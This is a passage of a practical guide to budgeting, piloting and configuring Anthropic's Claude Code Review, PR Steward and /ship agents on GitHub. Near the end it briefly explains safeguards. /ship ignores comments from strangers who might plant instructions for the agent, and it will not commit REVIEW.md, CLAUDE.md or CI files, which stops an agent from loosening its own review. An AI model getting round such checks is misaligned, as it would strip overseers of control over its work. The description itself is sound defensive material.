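The choice of row affects the bill more than the uncertainty about the price. Moving from $15 to $25 raises the bill by two thirds, while reviewing every push multiplies it by five. The figure in the last row is probably somewhat too high, because reviewing a nearly unchanged pull request again may use fewer tokens than the first review. Anthropic's rule of thumb, though, is to multiply the cost by the number of pushes.

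In a repository set to review every push, PR Steward's pushes trigger reviews too. If it pushes two fixes to each pull request, the number of reviews per pull request rises from five to seven, and the monthly cost rises from $30,000–50,000 to $42,000–70,000, excluding the cost of PR Steward's own tokens.

A few pull requests with unusually many reviews can also raise the total. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request from Anthropic's own account that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. At the March average, fifty rounds would cost $750 to $1,250. If four of the company's 400 pull requests each went through fifty rounds, they would add 180 reviews to the 2,000 in the table, or $2,700 to $4,500. The estimate should therefore use the mean number of pushes per pull request, which includes such cases, rather than the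 number on a typical one.

At the same prices, $10,000 in free credits buys about 400 to 667 reviews. With one review at opening, the example company would take the whole 30 days to use the credits at $25 a review, and at $15 it would have $4,000 left unused at the deadline. With a review after every push, it would run about 67 reviews a day and use up the credits in six to ten days. The October offer that 林 describes had the same 15 January deadline and $10,000 to $50,000 range as the Claude Ship credits, so the two are probably one grant, and a company shouldn't budget for both.

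### Measuring the cost in one repository

A team can get two of the three numbers in the formula for free before turning on an agent. GitHub's history shows how many pull requests the team opened last month, and the pages of 30 or 40 recent pull requests show how often people pushed to them. Counting commits instead of pushes would give too high a figure, because developers often push several commits at once.

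The company can get the third number only from a trial. The first repository it connects should resemble the ones it will connect later. It would underestimate the cost of reviews if it started with a documentation site full of short edits, and overestimate it if it started with its oldest, most tangled codebase. If the trial repository gets about 60 pull requests a month, a spend limit of $1,500 covers one review of each at the top of the March range.

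Suppose the pilot's 60 reviews cost $540, an average of $9. The estimate for 400 pull requests with one review each falls from $6,000–10,000 to $3,600. At an average of $40, the estimate would be $16,000, and the company would have found this out after spending $2,400, or $1,500 with the limit in place. If the weekly averages range from $5 to $15, a month of data doesn't justify a precise forecast, and the budget needs a margin.

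For the other two agents, the company can add one at a time and measure the change in its usage credits. If the same repository costs $900 in the second month, with PR Steward on and about as many pull requests as before, the extra $360 comes to $6 per pull request, or $2,400 a month across all 400. That figure includes any new reviews that PR Steward's pushes started, which the budget should cover too. The company can use the same subtraction for an approval policy in its first month of observe mode. The result includes the cost of the policy's classifiers, so nobody has to price them separately.

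Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, a guide for companies that use Claude Code, also recommends a small pilot to establish a baseline. It reports that companies spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month on Claude Code, and that 90% of users stay below $30 on each day they use it. If the 400 pull requests come from 40 developers, reviewing each one once at the March price also costs $150 to $250 per developer. Code Review could therefore double what such a company spends on Claude, even with the cheaper of the two automatic settings.

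### What Anthropic's results show

Anthropic's main figure from March is the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments, which rose from 16% before it adopted Code Review to 54% afterwards. The rise shows that more changes get some scrutiny, but it doesn't measure how many bugs Code Review kept out of the product. Anthropic also doesn't explain what makes a comment substantive or whether Claude's own comments count. If they do, part of the rise comes from simply turning on a tool that comments on code.

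Anthropic also didn't report a control group of similar pull requests that went without Code Review over the same period, and much else was changing, including how much code each engineer produced. A company whose reviewers already comment on most pull requests has less to gain than one that started at 16%.

The breakdown by size is more useful for a budget. Among pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5. Below 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. The 0.5 average must include small pull requests with no findings, so those with findings averaged about 1.6. At $15 a review, each finding on a small pull request would cost $30. Small reviews probably cost less than the overall average, but the findings also include minor points and older bugs, so an important new bug would cost more to find.

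Anthropic says engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but it isn't a measured error rate, because busy engineers may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it. A pilot team can get a better number by having someone judge every finding for two weeks as right and worth fixing, right but trivial, or wrong.

Anthropic also describes individual bugs that Code Review caught. In one case, a one-line change looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it alone. At TrueNAS, which makes storage software, Code Review found an existing bug in nearby code that erased a cache of encryption keys at every sync. Catching either bug would be worth many times the price of a $25 review. But Anthropic chose these examples, and they don't show how often such bugs turn up.

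林's October report repeats the March percentages exactly, so those figures probably describe the preview version rather than the faster one customers get today.

The more recent evidence comes from the Claude Code team. Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Anthropic cites the same result in its launch post for Claude Ship, where it acknowledges that Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process".

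Any of the other layers could have reduced reverts, and so could better coding models. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff. The pull request then has to pass CI checks and a separate security review. Unlike in the standard product, open findings from either review block the merge. A merge queue runs the checks again on the latest `main`. Anthropic's employees use most changes before customers do, and the team can switch a faulty feature off quickly. A customer who buys Code Review alone gets one part of this system.

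The timing also weakens the case. Anthropic was already running Code Review on nearly every pull request in March, so June probably doesn't work as a baseline from before adoption. The improvement over the summer may reflect a better reviewer or better habits around it, but it can't be the effect of adopting Code Review.

The reverted share can also fall while the number of reverts rises, and the number matters more to the people on call when something breaks. A team that merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% would have reverted 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, its reverted share would have fallen by 40%, but it would have reverted 60. Anthropic gives its figures only as "more than" double and "more than" 40%, so its actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

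### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Independent tests of Code Review itself are hard to find. On its product page, Anthropic quotes managers at the telecoms company TELUS and the car retailer Carvana, who say that the agents catch real issues and save time, but neither gives figures.

The nearest thing to an outside experiment is Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). Imbue, an AI company, built its own chain of three agents, in which one wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. It ran the chain on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects. Adding the review and fixes produced no statistically significant change in the average score.

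Imbue's reviewers flagged legitimate issues. The trouble Imbue describes arises when a weaker agent fixes them, because it can damage code that was already correct. This is not a test of Anthropic's agents, and benchmark tasks leave out much of what reviewers look for, such as whether a change fits the rest of the system. But it is a good reason to evaluate Code Review and PR Steward separately, since accurate findings don't guarantee good repairs.

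Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how the software company automated some of its code approvals. It began with pull requests that changed only tests. The system worked, but the company had just a handful of those each week, so its overall speed barely changed. It then built a more ambitious system in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each review a pull request separately. This is a company's account of its own project, again with no control group, but the first step suggests that a team should count the pull requests an approval policy would cover before estimating how much time it will save.

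### Judging the benefit in a pilot

Anthropic's training material suggests measuring AI review early on by the time to first review and the share of review comments resolved without a person working on the branch. Both measures are easy to collect and will almost certainly improve. An agent that starts within minutes will review sooner than busy colleagues, whether or not its comments are good.

The Claude Code team's own measures are harder to satisfy by accident. According to Wang, the team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the pull request waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, reasoning that if those rise, the team has only shifted time from reviewing to repairing.

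A company can include a comparison group, which Anthropic did not. With the repository in Manual mode, the pilot team could request reviews only for even-numbered pull requests. Developers shouldn't know in advance which number their pull request will get. At the end of the month, the team compares how long the pull requests in each group waited and how much time people spent reviewing them.

Reverts are too rare for a test of this size. If a company normally reverts 5% of its changes, 30 pull requests in each group would produce only one or two reverts per group, and any difference would be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 3% at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need about 1,500 pull requests in each group. At 400 a month, that would take seven and a half months, and the reviews would cost $22,500 to $37,500 at the March price.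 Few companies will want to run that test, so most will have to judge the effect on quality from the reviews' findings.

If an hour of a developer's time costs the company $100, a review at $15 to $25 has to save roughly 9 to 15 minutes to cover its cost. That seems achievable when it points a human reviewer straight to a bug in a long diff. It is harder when the review finds nothing and the human reads the whole diff anyway. If a pull request gets five reviews, together they have to save 45 to 75 minutes.

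Preventing failures can justify the cost even if nobody saves any reviewing time. Suppose a serious bug in production costs the company $5,000 in repairs and lost sales. Reviewing each of the 400 pull requests once pays for itself if it prevents about one to two such bugs a month. That is plausible for the online shop's billing code but not for its internal dashboards, where a bug causes an hour of annoyance. This difference is the best argument for reviewing some repositories and not others.

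### What the alternatives charge

The closest alternative is Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, an open-source tool that runs Claude inside a team's own CI jobs. Anthropic describes it as lighter and less expensive than Code Review but doesn't give an average price. The team pays for the tokens and the job's machine time, and has to write the instructions and maintain the setup. In exchange, the team controls which model reviews the code and how much code it reads. A team that finds Code Review too expensive for routine changes could use the Action for those.

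GitHub sells its own reviewer as part of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Copilot's review used to come with the subscription, but GitHub has charged for it by the token since 1 June 2026, according to Codacy's *GitHub Copilot Code Review used to be included*. Customers pay in AI credits worth one cent each, so the price of a $15 Anthropic review equals 1,500 credits. Codacy sells a competing product and has a reason to emphasize the change, so a buyer should check the current rates with GitHub.

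The whole organization shares one pool of credits, which Copilot's chat and coding agent also use. According to Codacy, reviews have no separate budget. A busy month of pull requests could therefore leave developers short of credits for other work. Code Review has a separate cap, so its cost is easier to contain.

Copilot can also approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the feature in September as a public preview, nearly three months before Claude Approvals. It is off by default, and administrators can allow it for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready, as part of the review the team already pays for. With Claude Ship, a separate agent makes the approval decision and uses its own tokens. Unlike Claude Ship, the Copilot preview is also available on individual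 plans.

Teams whose agents open many of their pull requests should check how each service handles them. A bot has no Copilot license to charge, so Copilot reviews its pull requests automatically only if the organization has allowed reviews for people without a license, as GitHub (2026) explained in August. GitHub then bills the organization directly, a cost that a company would miss if it budgeted by counting its licensed developers.

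| Service | How the customer pays | Known average per review |
|---|---|---|
| Code Review | By the token, from usage credits | $15–25 (March 2026, preview) |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | By the token, plus CI machine time | None known; Anthropic calls it cheaper |
| Copilot code review | By the token, from a shared pool of AI credits | None known |
| A flat-rate reviewer | A fixed fee, often per developer | Depends on the number of reviews |

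One service may use ten times as many tokens as another on the same diff, so the one with the lower price per token may not be the cheaper one. A team can compare two services fairly by running both on the same 20 or 30 pull requests, dividing each service's bill by the number of bugs it found that the team chose to fix, and looking at which bugs only one of them found.

### Paying by use or paying a flat fee

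Some commenters quoted by InfoQ in April doubted that $15 to $25 per pull request was practical for teams with a high volume, and others thought it would put off small teams. The concern about small teams is weaker than it looks, because a team with 20 pull requests a month would pay $300 to $500 to have each one reviewed once, and could pay nothing in a month when it merged nothing.

The main argument for paying by use is that the customer can spend the money where a bug would be expensive. It also removes the seller's reason to keep reviews shallow. A vendor that charges every customer the same fee earns more when its agents read less, and the customer may not notice until a bug gets through. Charging by the token tempts the vendor to have its agents read more than they need to, but the customer can see an expensive review on the bill.

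The argument for a flat fee is that nobody has to watch the bill. If two agents get stuck in a loop or a branch goes through fifty review rounds, the vendor covers the extra cost. Developers can push small commits without wondering whether each one will cost the company another $20. This matters more as agents write more of the code, because a fee per developer stays the same even when each developer's agents open twice as many pull requests.

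A hypothetical flat-fee service at $30 per developer per month would cost the company with 40 developers $1,200, the price of 48 to 80 reviews at Anthropic's March average. If the company wants reviews only for the 40 pull requests a month that touch billing, Code Review is cheaper at $600 to $1,000. If it wants all 400 reviewed, Code Review costs five to eight times as much as the flat fee and would have to find considerably more bugs, or considerably worse ones, to be worth it.

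A buyer should check a flat-rate service's terms for limits on the number or size of reviews, and shouldn't assume that the price will last. Copilot's reviews, for example, were part of a subscription until GitHub started metering them. A one-year contract with a fixed price is worth more than a low monthly fee that the vendor can change.

The company can also combine the two. At the hypothetical fee, it could run the flat-rate service on everything for $1,200 and request a Code Review for the riskiest quarter of its pull requests for another $1,500 to $2,500. The total of $2,700 to $3,700 is less than half the cost of running Code Review once on every pull request.

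## Connecting GitHub and turning on Code Review

The setup moves from Claude to GitHub and back, so if the Owner and the GitHub administrator are different people, they should do it together. During the preview, Anthropic did not let companies add Code Review to a custom role, so an Owner who wants a platform engineer to do the Claude steps may have to make that engineer an Owner too.

### The steps in order

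1. Open the Claude Ship page in Claude's admin settings. The "Turn on Claude Ship" button on Anthropic's product page leads there. Older instructions lead to the Claude Code page of the same settings, so an Owner who can't find Code Review on one page should try the other.
2. Start the setup in the Code Review section. The button was labeled "Setup" or "Configure" in different preview-era instructions. It opens the installation page of the Claude GitHub App.
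3. Pick the GitHub organization that owns the code, select one repository, read the permissions and approve them.
4. Back in Claude, enable the same repository for Code Review.
5. Set a monthly limit for the Claude Code Review service on the Usage page, before anyone opens a pull request in that repository.
6. Choose when reviews start, from the Review Behavior menu beside the repository's name.
7. Choose the Quick, Standard or Deep review level for the repository.
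8. Open a test pull request.

Developers don't have to install or configure anything themselves. These steps are for github.com. A company with its own GitHub server first has to connect it through a separate procedure.

### What the app is allowed to do

An Anthropic help article from the preview period lists read and write access to contents, issues and pull requests. That list is incomplete. Code Review also uses write access to checks, according to Anthropic's setup documentation. The administrator can read the current list of permissions on GitHub's installation page before approving them.

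| Permission | What it allows | Where Claude Ship needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, read | Reading the code and files such as REVIEW.md | All three agents |
| Contents, write | Pushing commits to a branch | PR Steward |
| Pull requests, read and write | Reading the diff and discussion, posting comments and reviews | All three agents |
| Issues, read and write | Reading bug reports and task descriptions, replying to them, opening new ones | Mainly other Claude features |
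| Checks, write | Publishing a result beside the CI checks | Code Review and Claude Approvals |

GitHub doesn't let an administrator accept some of an app's permissions and refuse others, so a company that wants only Code Review must still give the app permission to change code. Write access to contents also covers merging, so the permissions alone would not stop an agent from merging a pull request. Branch protection can prevent this, unless someone has added the Claude app to its bypass list.

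GitHub lets the administrator give the app access to all repositories or only selected ones, and "all" includes any repository the company creates later. For a trial, the administrator should select only one repository.

The Owner has to enable a repository in Claude before reviews can start, even if the app already has access to it. This is why step 4 repeats a choice made in step 3. An Owner can later turn off Code Review for a repository without changing the app, which other Claude features may still be using.

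### When reviews start

**Once after PR creation** starts one review when a developer opens a pull request or marks a draft as ready. It is the best setting for a trial, because every pull request gets the same treatment and the bill is easy to predict. But it doesn't review later commits automatically. If the developer of the tax fix rewrites the function after the first review, the findings describe code that no longer exists. The developer can comment `@claude review` before merging to get a review of the final version.

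**After every push** covers those later commits, including mistakes made while fixing an earlier finding. Code Review also closes a comment thread when it detects that a push has fixed the problem. The cost grows with the number of pushes, and an agent that pushes its own fixes can start a loop in which each fix triggers another review. The setting suits a repository where developers push only finished work and a late mistake would be serious.

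**Manual** lets developers decide when to request a review. Anthropic recommends it for busy repositories where a team wants to select certain pull requests or wait until a change is ready. Developers have to remember to ask, though, and they are least likely to do so when a change looks routine. A team using this setting should write down which changes need a review, such as any change to the billing folder.

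The setting applies to the whole repository, but a developer can comment `@claude review always` to have Code Review review one risky pull request on every push. An approval policy can also change when automatic reviews run, so a team that adds one later should recheck this setting.

### Quick, Standard and Deep

An Owner can choose the level for each repository, but neither the launch post nor the product page explains how the levels differ beyond what their names suggest.

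The local `/code-review` command has an effort setting that runs from low to max. At low, it reports only the highest-confidence findings. Higher settings give broader coverage and include less certain findings. If Code Review's three levels work similarly, Deep will catch more bugs but also post more false alarms.

Standard is the sensible level for a trial, since it gives the team a baseline. Quick may be enough for documentation or an internal dashboard. Deep is worth trying on code that handles payments, logins or changes to a database's structure, where a missed bug does far more harm than an unnecessary comment. Each repository can have only one level, so a company that keeps its billing code and help pages together has to choose the level that suits the billing code and pay for it on the help pages too.

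### The test pull request

The first test should be a harmless change, such as a corrected code comment. The developer should open the pull request as ready for review, because automatic reviews skip drafts. A check named Claude Code Review should appear within a few minutes. In Manual mode, it appears after someone comments `@claude review`.

Most reviews now finish in six to ten minutes, according to 林. If Code Review finds nothing, it updates the check to show that and may also post a short confirmation.

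A clean result on a harmless change shows that the connection works. To test the quality of the reviews, the team can reintroduce a bug it has already fixed on a new branch, open a draft pull request with a neutral title and comment `@claude review`. GitHub doesn't let anyone merge a draft, so the bug can't reach `main` by accident. The agents may find the original fix if they can read the repository's history, so a missed bug is stronger evidence about review quality than a caught one.

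The Owner can use the same bug to choose a review level. After a review at Standard, the Owner switches the repository to Deep, and a developer requests a review of a second draft pull request with the same code. A new draft is better because the first review's comments on the old one would reveal the bug. Each review costs money, so three or four bugs are enough.

### How a review turns suspicions into comments

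When the agents read the shop's tax fix, one might follow the new rounding function into the refund code and find a possible bug that rounds refunds twice. Another might find the same possible bug while checking unusual orders. InfoQ reported that larger and more complex pull requests got more agents during the preview.

Anthropic describes the verification step that follows as adversarial, which suggests that the verifier tries to prove the finding wrong. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's own Claude Code team, other agents vote on each finding and only the findings that survive reach the pull request. If the refund code never calls the new function, verification should remove the finding before the developer sees it.

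Code Review merges duplicate findings, ranks the rest and posts each one on the line it concerns. It also posts a summary in the body of the review. Each finding describes in a few sentences the problem, what triggers it and how to fix it. Developers can expand the "Why this was flagged" section to see how Claude checked the finding.

| Label | Meaning | What it could be in the tax fix |
|---|---|---|
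| Important | A bug to fix before merging | Refunds now round twice |
| Nit | A minor problem that need not hold up the merge | The new function breaks a naming rule in the project's instructions |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was there before this change | An older function taxes items that should be exempt |

To dismiss a finding, the developer resolves its thread on GitHub. Replying to the comment doesn't dismiss the finding, and Code Review doesn't answer replies. Each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic collects the counts after the merge and uses them to tune the reviewer, but a thumbs-down doesn't affect the current pull request.

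The Claude Code Review check lists every finding by severity in its details. The last line gives the totals in a form that a CI job can read, so teams can use one to block a merge when there are Important findings. That line labels the count of Important findings `normal`, a name left over from an earlier version of the labels, so a job that looks for `important` won't find the count.

The verification step can only remove findings, so it doesn't help with bugs that all the agents missed. In his own logs, paddo counted 51 cases where a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one developer's records, he may have sought a second opinion mostly on difficult changes, and his Claude reviews may not have come from the Code Review service. Even so, a rate that high is a good reason to keep a human reviewer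 on important code, even when Code Review finds nothing.

### Telling Code Review what matters

Code Review reads two kinds of instruction file. CLAUDE.md holds general project instructions, which Claude Code also follows when it writes code. When a pull request breaks one of these instructions, Code Review reports a Nit. It also points out when a change has made the instructions outdated. A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder applies only to the files under that folder.

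REVIEW.md is for reviews. It sits in the repository's top folder and contains plain written instructions, with no special syntax to learn. A team can use it to redefine the severity labels, limit the number of Nits, exclude files, require evidence for a claim, or add checks of its own. A short one for the online shop might look like this:

```markdown
# How to review the shop's code

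## Severity
A finding is Important if customers could pay the wrong amount,
lose an order, see someone else's data or be unable to check out.
Treat other findings as Nits.

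## Look for
- Prices stored as anything other than whole cents
- Tax changes that come without a test for refunds

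## Ignore
- Translations in `locales/` and third-party code in `vendor/`
- Spelling and formatting, which CI covers

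## Comments
Post three Nits at most, and none from the second review onward.
Name the file and line that support each claim.
```

The rule about whole cents also belongs in CLAUDE.md, because agents that write billing code need it as much as agents that review it. If the rule were only in CLAUDE.md, a violation would normally count only as a Nit. Under the shop's definition, it counts as Important if a customer could pay the wrong amount.

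The limit on Nits in later reviews matters most in a repository that reviews every push, because otherwise a one-line fix can go through several rounds of review over style.

According to the newer documentation, the agents that find and verify bugs receive this file alongside Anthropic's own guidance, and those that rank and report findings consult it. Older guides overstate its influence. In August, Anthropic described it as the highest-priority instruction for every agent in the review. A team should therefore test a new rule on a real pull request to check that it has the intended effect. Anthropic also warns that a long file dilutes the most important rules.

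Osmani suggests running `/code-review` a few times first and basing the rules on what it catches and gets wrong, rather than on guesswork. Since version 2.1.333 of Claude Code, released on 30 November, the local command reads REVIEW.md from the default branch, the same file that the GitHub service already uses, according to Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026). Osmani says the command ignores the file, which was true when he published his guide six days before the release.

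If the service also reads the copy on the default branch, as this implies, a developer can't edit REVIEW.md in a pull request to relax the rules for that pull request. A new rule would have no effect until someone merges it. The `/ship` command won't commit changes to REVIEW.md or CLAUDE.md, so a developer has to commit those by hand.

A careless edit to REVIEW.md can hide a few comments. If a CI job blocks merges on Important findings, narrowing the definition of Important can also let through merges the job would otherwise have blocked. It makes sense to add the file to CODEOWNERS and require an owner's approval for changes to it.

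### When something goes wrong

| What you see | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No check appears on a new pull request | It is a draft or comes from a fork, the repository is in Manual mode, or Code Review is off for it | Comment `@claude review`, or correct the repository's settings |
| A `@claude review` comment has no effect | It is attached to a line of the diff, has other text in front of the command, or comes from someone without write access | Post it as a general comment that starts with the command |
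| The check's title reports a failure or a timeout | The review broke off; Code Review retries some of these by itself | Comment `@claude review` or click Re-run, which does not work for forks |
| The check reports findings, but the diff shows no comments | Someone pushed during the review and the lines moved | Open the check's details, or look under "Additional findings" in the review |
| A single comment about the budget | Code Review has reached its monthly limit, or the usage credits have run out | Follow the link in the comment to the page where an administrator can fix it |

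Failed and successful reviews both end with a neutral check of the same color, so it's worth reading the check's title to see whether the review failed. If someone requests a review while another is running on the same pull request, Code Review queues the request, and the delay can look like a fault.

If a repository is missing from the list in Claude, it's usually because the GitHub administrator didn't include it when installing the app. The administrator can add it in the GitHub organization's settings, under installed apps. If the repository is already included there, Anthropic suggests disconnecting and reconnecting GitHub in Claude's connectors.

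Large companies have other causes to check. If the company creates and controls its employees' GitHub accounts through Enterprise Managed Users, an enterprise administrator may have to authorize Claude separately. If the company restricts GitHub access to certain IP addresses, the app may be unable to reach the code. GitHub has a setting that accepts the addresses an installed app has registered, so the administrator doesn't have to enter Anthropic's by hand.

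For customers with data residency, the cause may be that the product doesn't support their repositories. The help article from the preview period excludes repositories on ghe.com, but the October report by claudenews contradicts it. A company in this position should ask Anthropic before troubleshooting permissions.

If the comments are mostly noise, the team should first find out which tool is posting them. *Calming Down Claude's Code Reviews* (mergesort, 2026) parodies a long review of a change to one string, full of praise and invented worries, and recommends REVIEW.md as the remedy. But the sample review begins with the time Claude took to finish a "task", a link to a job and a list of ticked boxes, which is how the Claude Code GitHub Action usually reports its work. A team that sees comments like these should check the repository for a workflow file, because its instructions may be the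 cause. A repository with both the Action and Code Review turned on can get two sets of comments on every pull request.

If Code Review itself is noisy, the fix depends on the kind of noise. If it posts too many Nits, they need a cap. False alarms about how the code behaves should become rarer if REVIEW.md requires a file and line for every such claim, and a lower review level may also help. Old bugs can also distract from new ones. InfoQ describes a reviewer at Anthropic that spent most of its effort on pre-existing code. Such findings may be correct, but someone making a small fix can rarely deal with them all. A rule that limits Pre-existing findings to files in the diff, or to serious bugs, would keep the review focused on the change.

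For each repository, the analytics page shows how many comments Code Review closed because a developer fixed the problem. The team can compare that number with the number of comments posted, before and after a change to REVIEW.md. In "Once after PR creation" mode, no later review runs to close the threads, so the team has to count the fixed findings itself.

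## Adding PR Steward to fix pull requests

A trial of PR Steward needs closer supervision than a trial of Code Review, whose mistaken comments developers can ignore. PR Steward changes code, and a mistaken commit stays on the branch until someone notices it.

### Turning it on for one repository

The GitHub App from the Code Review setup already has permission to push commits, so the GitHub administrator probably has nothing more to install. The remaining steps are in Claude:

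1. Choose a repository where Code Review already works and where branch protection requires an approving review.
2. Create a monthly spend limit for PR Steward, which has none by default.
3. On the Claude Ship page of the admin settings, turn on PR Steward for that repository only.
4. Select Manual mode.
5. Find an open pull request with a failing check and comment `@claude steward` on it.

In Manual mode, PR Steward starts only when a developer posts that comment. Outside Manual mode, it starts on its own when a pull request needs work. Anthropic advises teams to begin in Manual mode and turn the agent on by default "once your team trusts it".

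Anthropic doesn't explain this advice further, but there are practical reasons for it. A developer who has asked for a fix expects a new commit and is likely to read it. An agent that starts on its own may push while the author is still editing the same branch, and Git will then reject the author's next push until they pull the agent's commit. The author also usually knows whether a check failed because of a typo or because people disagree about what the code should do, and PR Steward is a much safer choice for the typo.

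A team can decide when to leave Manual mode by tracking the first 20 runs. For each run, it records whether PR Steward was fixing a check, a conflict or a review comment, and whether the author kept, edited or undid the commit. If authors kept 18 of the 20 commits and the other two were fixes for merge conflicts, the team knows to read merge conflict fixes most carefully after it changes the setting.

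### One run, from a failed check to a fix

Suppose the online shop rounds sales tax on each item when it should round once per order. For three $1.05 items taxed at 8%, the tax on each item is 8.4 cents, which rounds to 8, so the old code charges 24 cents in tax. The tax on the whole order is 25.2 cents, which rounds to 25. The developer corrects the function and pushes the change, but an old test still checks for 24 cents, so the CI check fails.

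The developer comments `@claude steward` and goes back to other work. PR Steward runs in Anthropic's cloud, so it doesn't need the developer's computer. To fix the check, it has to use the job's log and the code to find out why the test failed. Here the right fix is to change the test's expected tax to 25 cents. PR Steward pushes that change as a commit, and CI runs again.

Anthropic says PR Steward posts a comment after every push explaining what it changed and how to undo it. The pull request's author should also read the diff, because the comment may leave out a side effect that the agent didn't detect.

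The developer can steer the work with a comment such as "@claude tax is now rounded once per order, so update the old test and leave the tax function alone". This tells the agent the intended behavior, which it can't reliably work out from a failed test, and rules out changing the tax function to make the old test pass.

Commits that PR Steward has already pushed presumably stay on the branch after `@claude stop`. A developer who wants to undo one should stop the agent first, then follow the instructions in its comment. Undoing a fix while PR Steward is still active makes the check fail again, which could prompt it to repeat the fix.

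The TELUS and Carvana quotations on Anthropic's product page also describe PR Steward. Vatsal Bhatt, a director of engineering at TELUS, says it helped contributors fix problems that Code Review had found. His team still keeps a person in the loop. Alex Devkar, a senior vice president at Carvana, says teams in the company's pilot spend less time working through review feedback and can adapt how the agent suggests changes and organizes feedback. Both quotations are about review comments, so they provide no evidence on how well PR Steward repairs failing checks or resolves conflicts.

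### Pull requests it skips

According to Cornelißen, PR Steward skips drafts and pull requests from forks or bots. He doesn't say whether `@claude steward` overrides any of these exclusions. `@claude review` works on drafts, so a team could test whether `@claude steward` does too.

Drafts are excluded, so developers can keep the agent off unfinished work by opening a pull request as a draft and marking it as ready when they want help. This works even in a repository where the agent starts by default.

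Many companies use a bot to propose updates to the outside software libraries they depend on, and those updates often break a test. If Cornelißen is right that PR Steward excludes pull requests opened by bots, a developer still has to fix these updates, even though PR Steward seems well suited to the task. The same may apply to pull requests from a company's own coding agents, if those agents open them under a bot account.

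### Why branch protection is still needed

Anthropic designed PR Steward not to approve or merge pull requests. The GitHub App's permissions don't enforce that, so branch protection has to.

PR Steward can also cause a merge indirectly. Suppose a colleague has approved the tax fix, the author has turned on auto-merge, and only one failing check is blocking the pull request. If PR Steward pushes a repair and the check passes, GitHub merges the branch before anyone has read the last commit.

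GitHub has two branch protection settings that close this gap. One dismisses existing approvals when someone pushes new commits that change the code. The other requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. With either setting, the pull request needs another approval after PR Steward's repair. This adds waiting, because a colleague who has already approved the change has to come back for a one-line fix. The extra wait is worth it for the billing code but may not be for the help pages.

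CI checks need to be required too, or someone could merge while PR Steward is still working on a failure.

### Running the same work without an administrator

A developer who can't change the organization's settings can use commands in Claude Code instead. Osmani wrote his guide for developers and tech leads in this position. `/ship` comes with the latest version of Claude Code, so a developer who doesn't have it should update first. On 24 November, Pogorelec described it as still rolling out in Claude Code and the desktop app.

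| Task | What the developer enters | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Look for bugs before pushing | `/code-review` in Claude Code | The developer's own session |
| Open a pull request and follow it up | `/ship` in Claude Code | The developer's own session |
| Look after a pull request that is already open | `/steward` in Claude Code | The developer's own session |
| Have the organization's agent look after it | `@claude steward` in a GitHub comment | Anthropic's cloud, by default |

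The commands in the last two rows are easy to confuse. `/steward` needs no setup by an administrator and counts toward the developer's own Claude Code usage. `@claude steward` works only where an administrator has turned on PR Steward, and it draws on the organization's usage credits.

For a branch that has no pull request yet, `/ship` works in four steps:

1. It commits the developer's pending changes, creating a branch if necessary, and writes the commit message from what happened in the session. It announces the commit beforehand, and the developer can cancel by pressing Esc.
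2. It pushes the branch and opens the pull request in the developer's name.
3. It runs `/code-review`, unless the organization's Code Review agent has already reviewed that commit, and fixes the findings it judges to be valid.
4. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, conflicts and review comments. The watch ends early if someone merges or closes the pull request.

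Because the pull request is in the developer's name, GitHub won't let that developer approve it, even if Claude wrote every line. It also shouldn't count as a bot's pull request, so PR Steward could work on it too.

The watch is part of the developer's session, so if that session is on a laptop, it probably can't respond while the laptop is asleep. A developer going on holiday would do better to ask for PR Steward, if the team has it.

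A developer can add options to the command. `/ship high` runs it at high effort, `/ship 41` works on pull request number 41, and `/ship stop` ends the watch. By default, the command reads comments only from the developer, people with write access and the Claude GitHub App. This probably protects against strangers who post instructions for the agent. The developer can include a bot's comments by adding its name, as in `/ship +my-lint-bot`. The command checks the bot's claims against the code before acting on them.

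### What `/ship` will not commit

`/ship` won't commit files whose names suggest they contain secrets, such as passwords. It also won't commit files that set rules, including `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and anything in the `.claude/` or `.github/` folders.

This stops the agent from quietly relaxing the instructions for its own review or changing the CI jobs that test its work. It also covers the approval policy, which is in `.claude/`.

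In a public repository, `/ship` doesn't commit the developer's pending changes. The developer has to commit them before the command can continue, unless the pull request already exists, in which case the command works on it without them. Osmani doesn't give the reason, but it is probably that anyone can read a public branch as soon as it is on GitHub, so a file committed by mistake would be exposed at once.

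### Plans and billing for the commands

Osmani's guide doesn't specify a plan for `/ship` or `/steward`. Since both run in an ordinary Claude Code session, they should be available on every plan that includes Claude Code. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's costs lists Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise. The Free tier in Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* isn't on that list, so Free users probably can't run the commands.

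Anthropic may not have said how `/ship` is billed, but the billing follows from where the commands run. On Pro, Max and Team, and for the remaining seat-based users on Enterprise, the work should count toward the developer's own usage limits. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes two limits, one for each five-hour period and one for each week. The promotion raised the weekly limit by half but ended on 19 August. Enterprise customers on usage-based seats pay for the tokens instead.

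A long watch could therefore use up part of the allowance that the developer needs for writing code. Running `/usage` before and after a typical pull request shows how much. Claude Code costs large companies an average of about $13 per developer for each day of use. For customers who pay by the token, if following up one pull request costs $6, it adds nearly half of that daily average.

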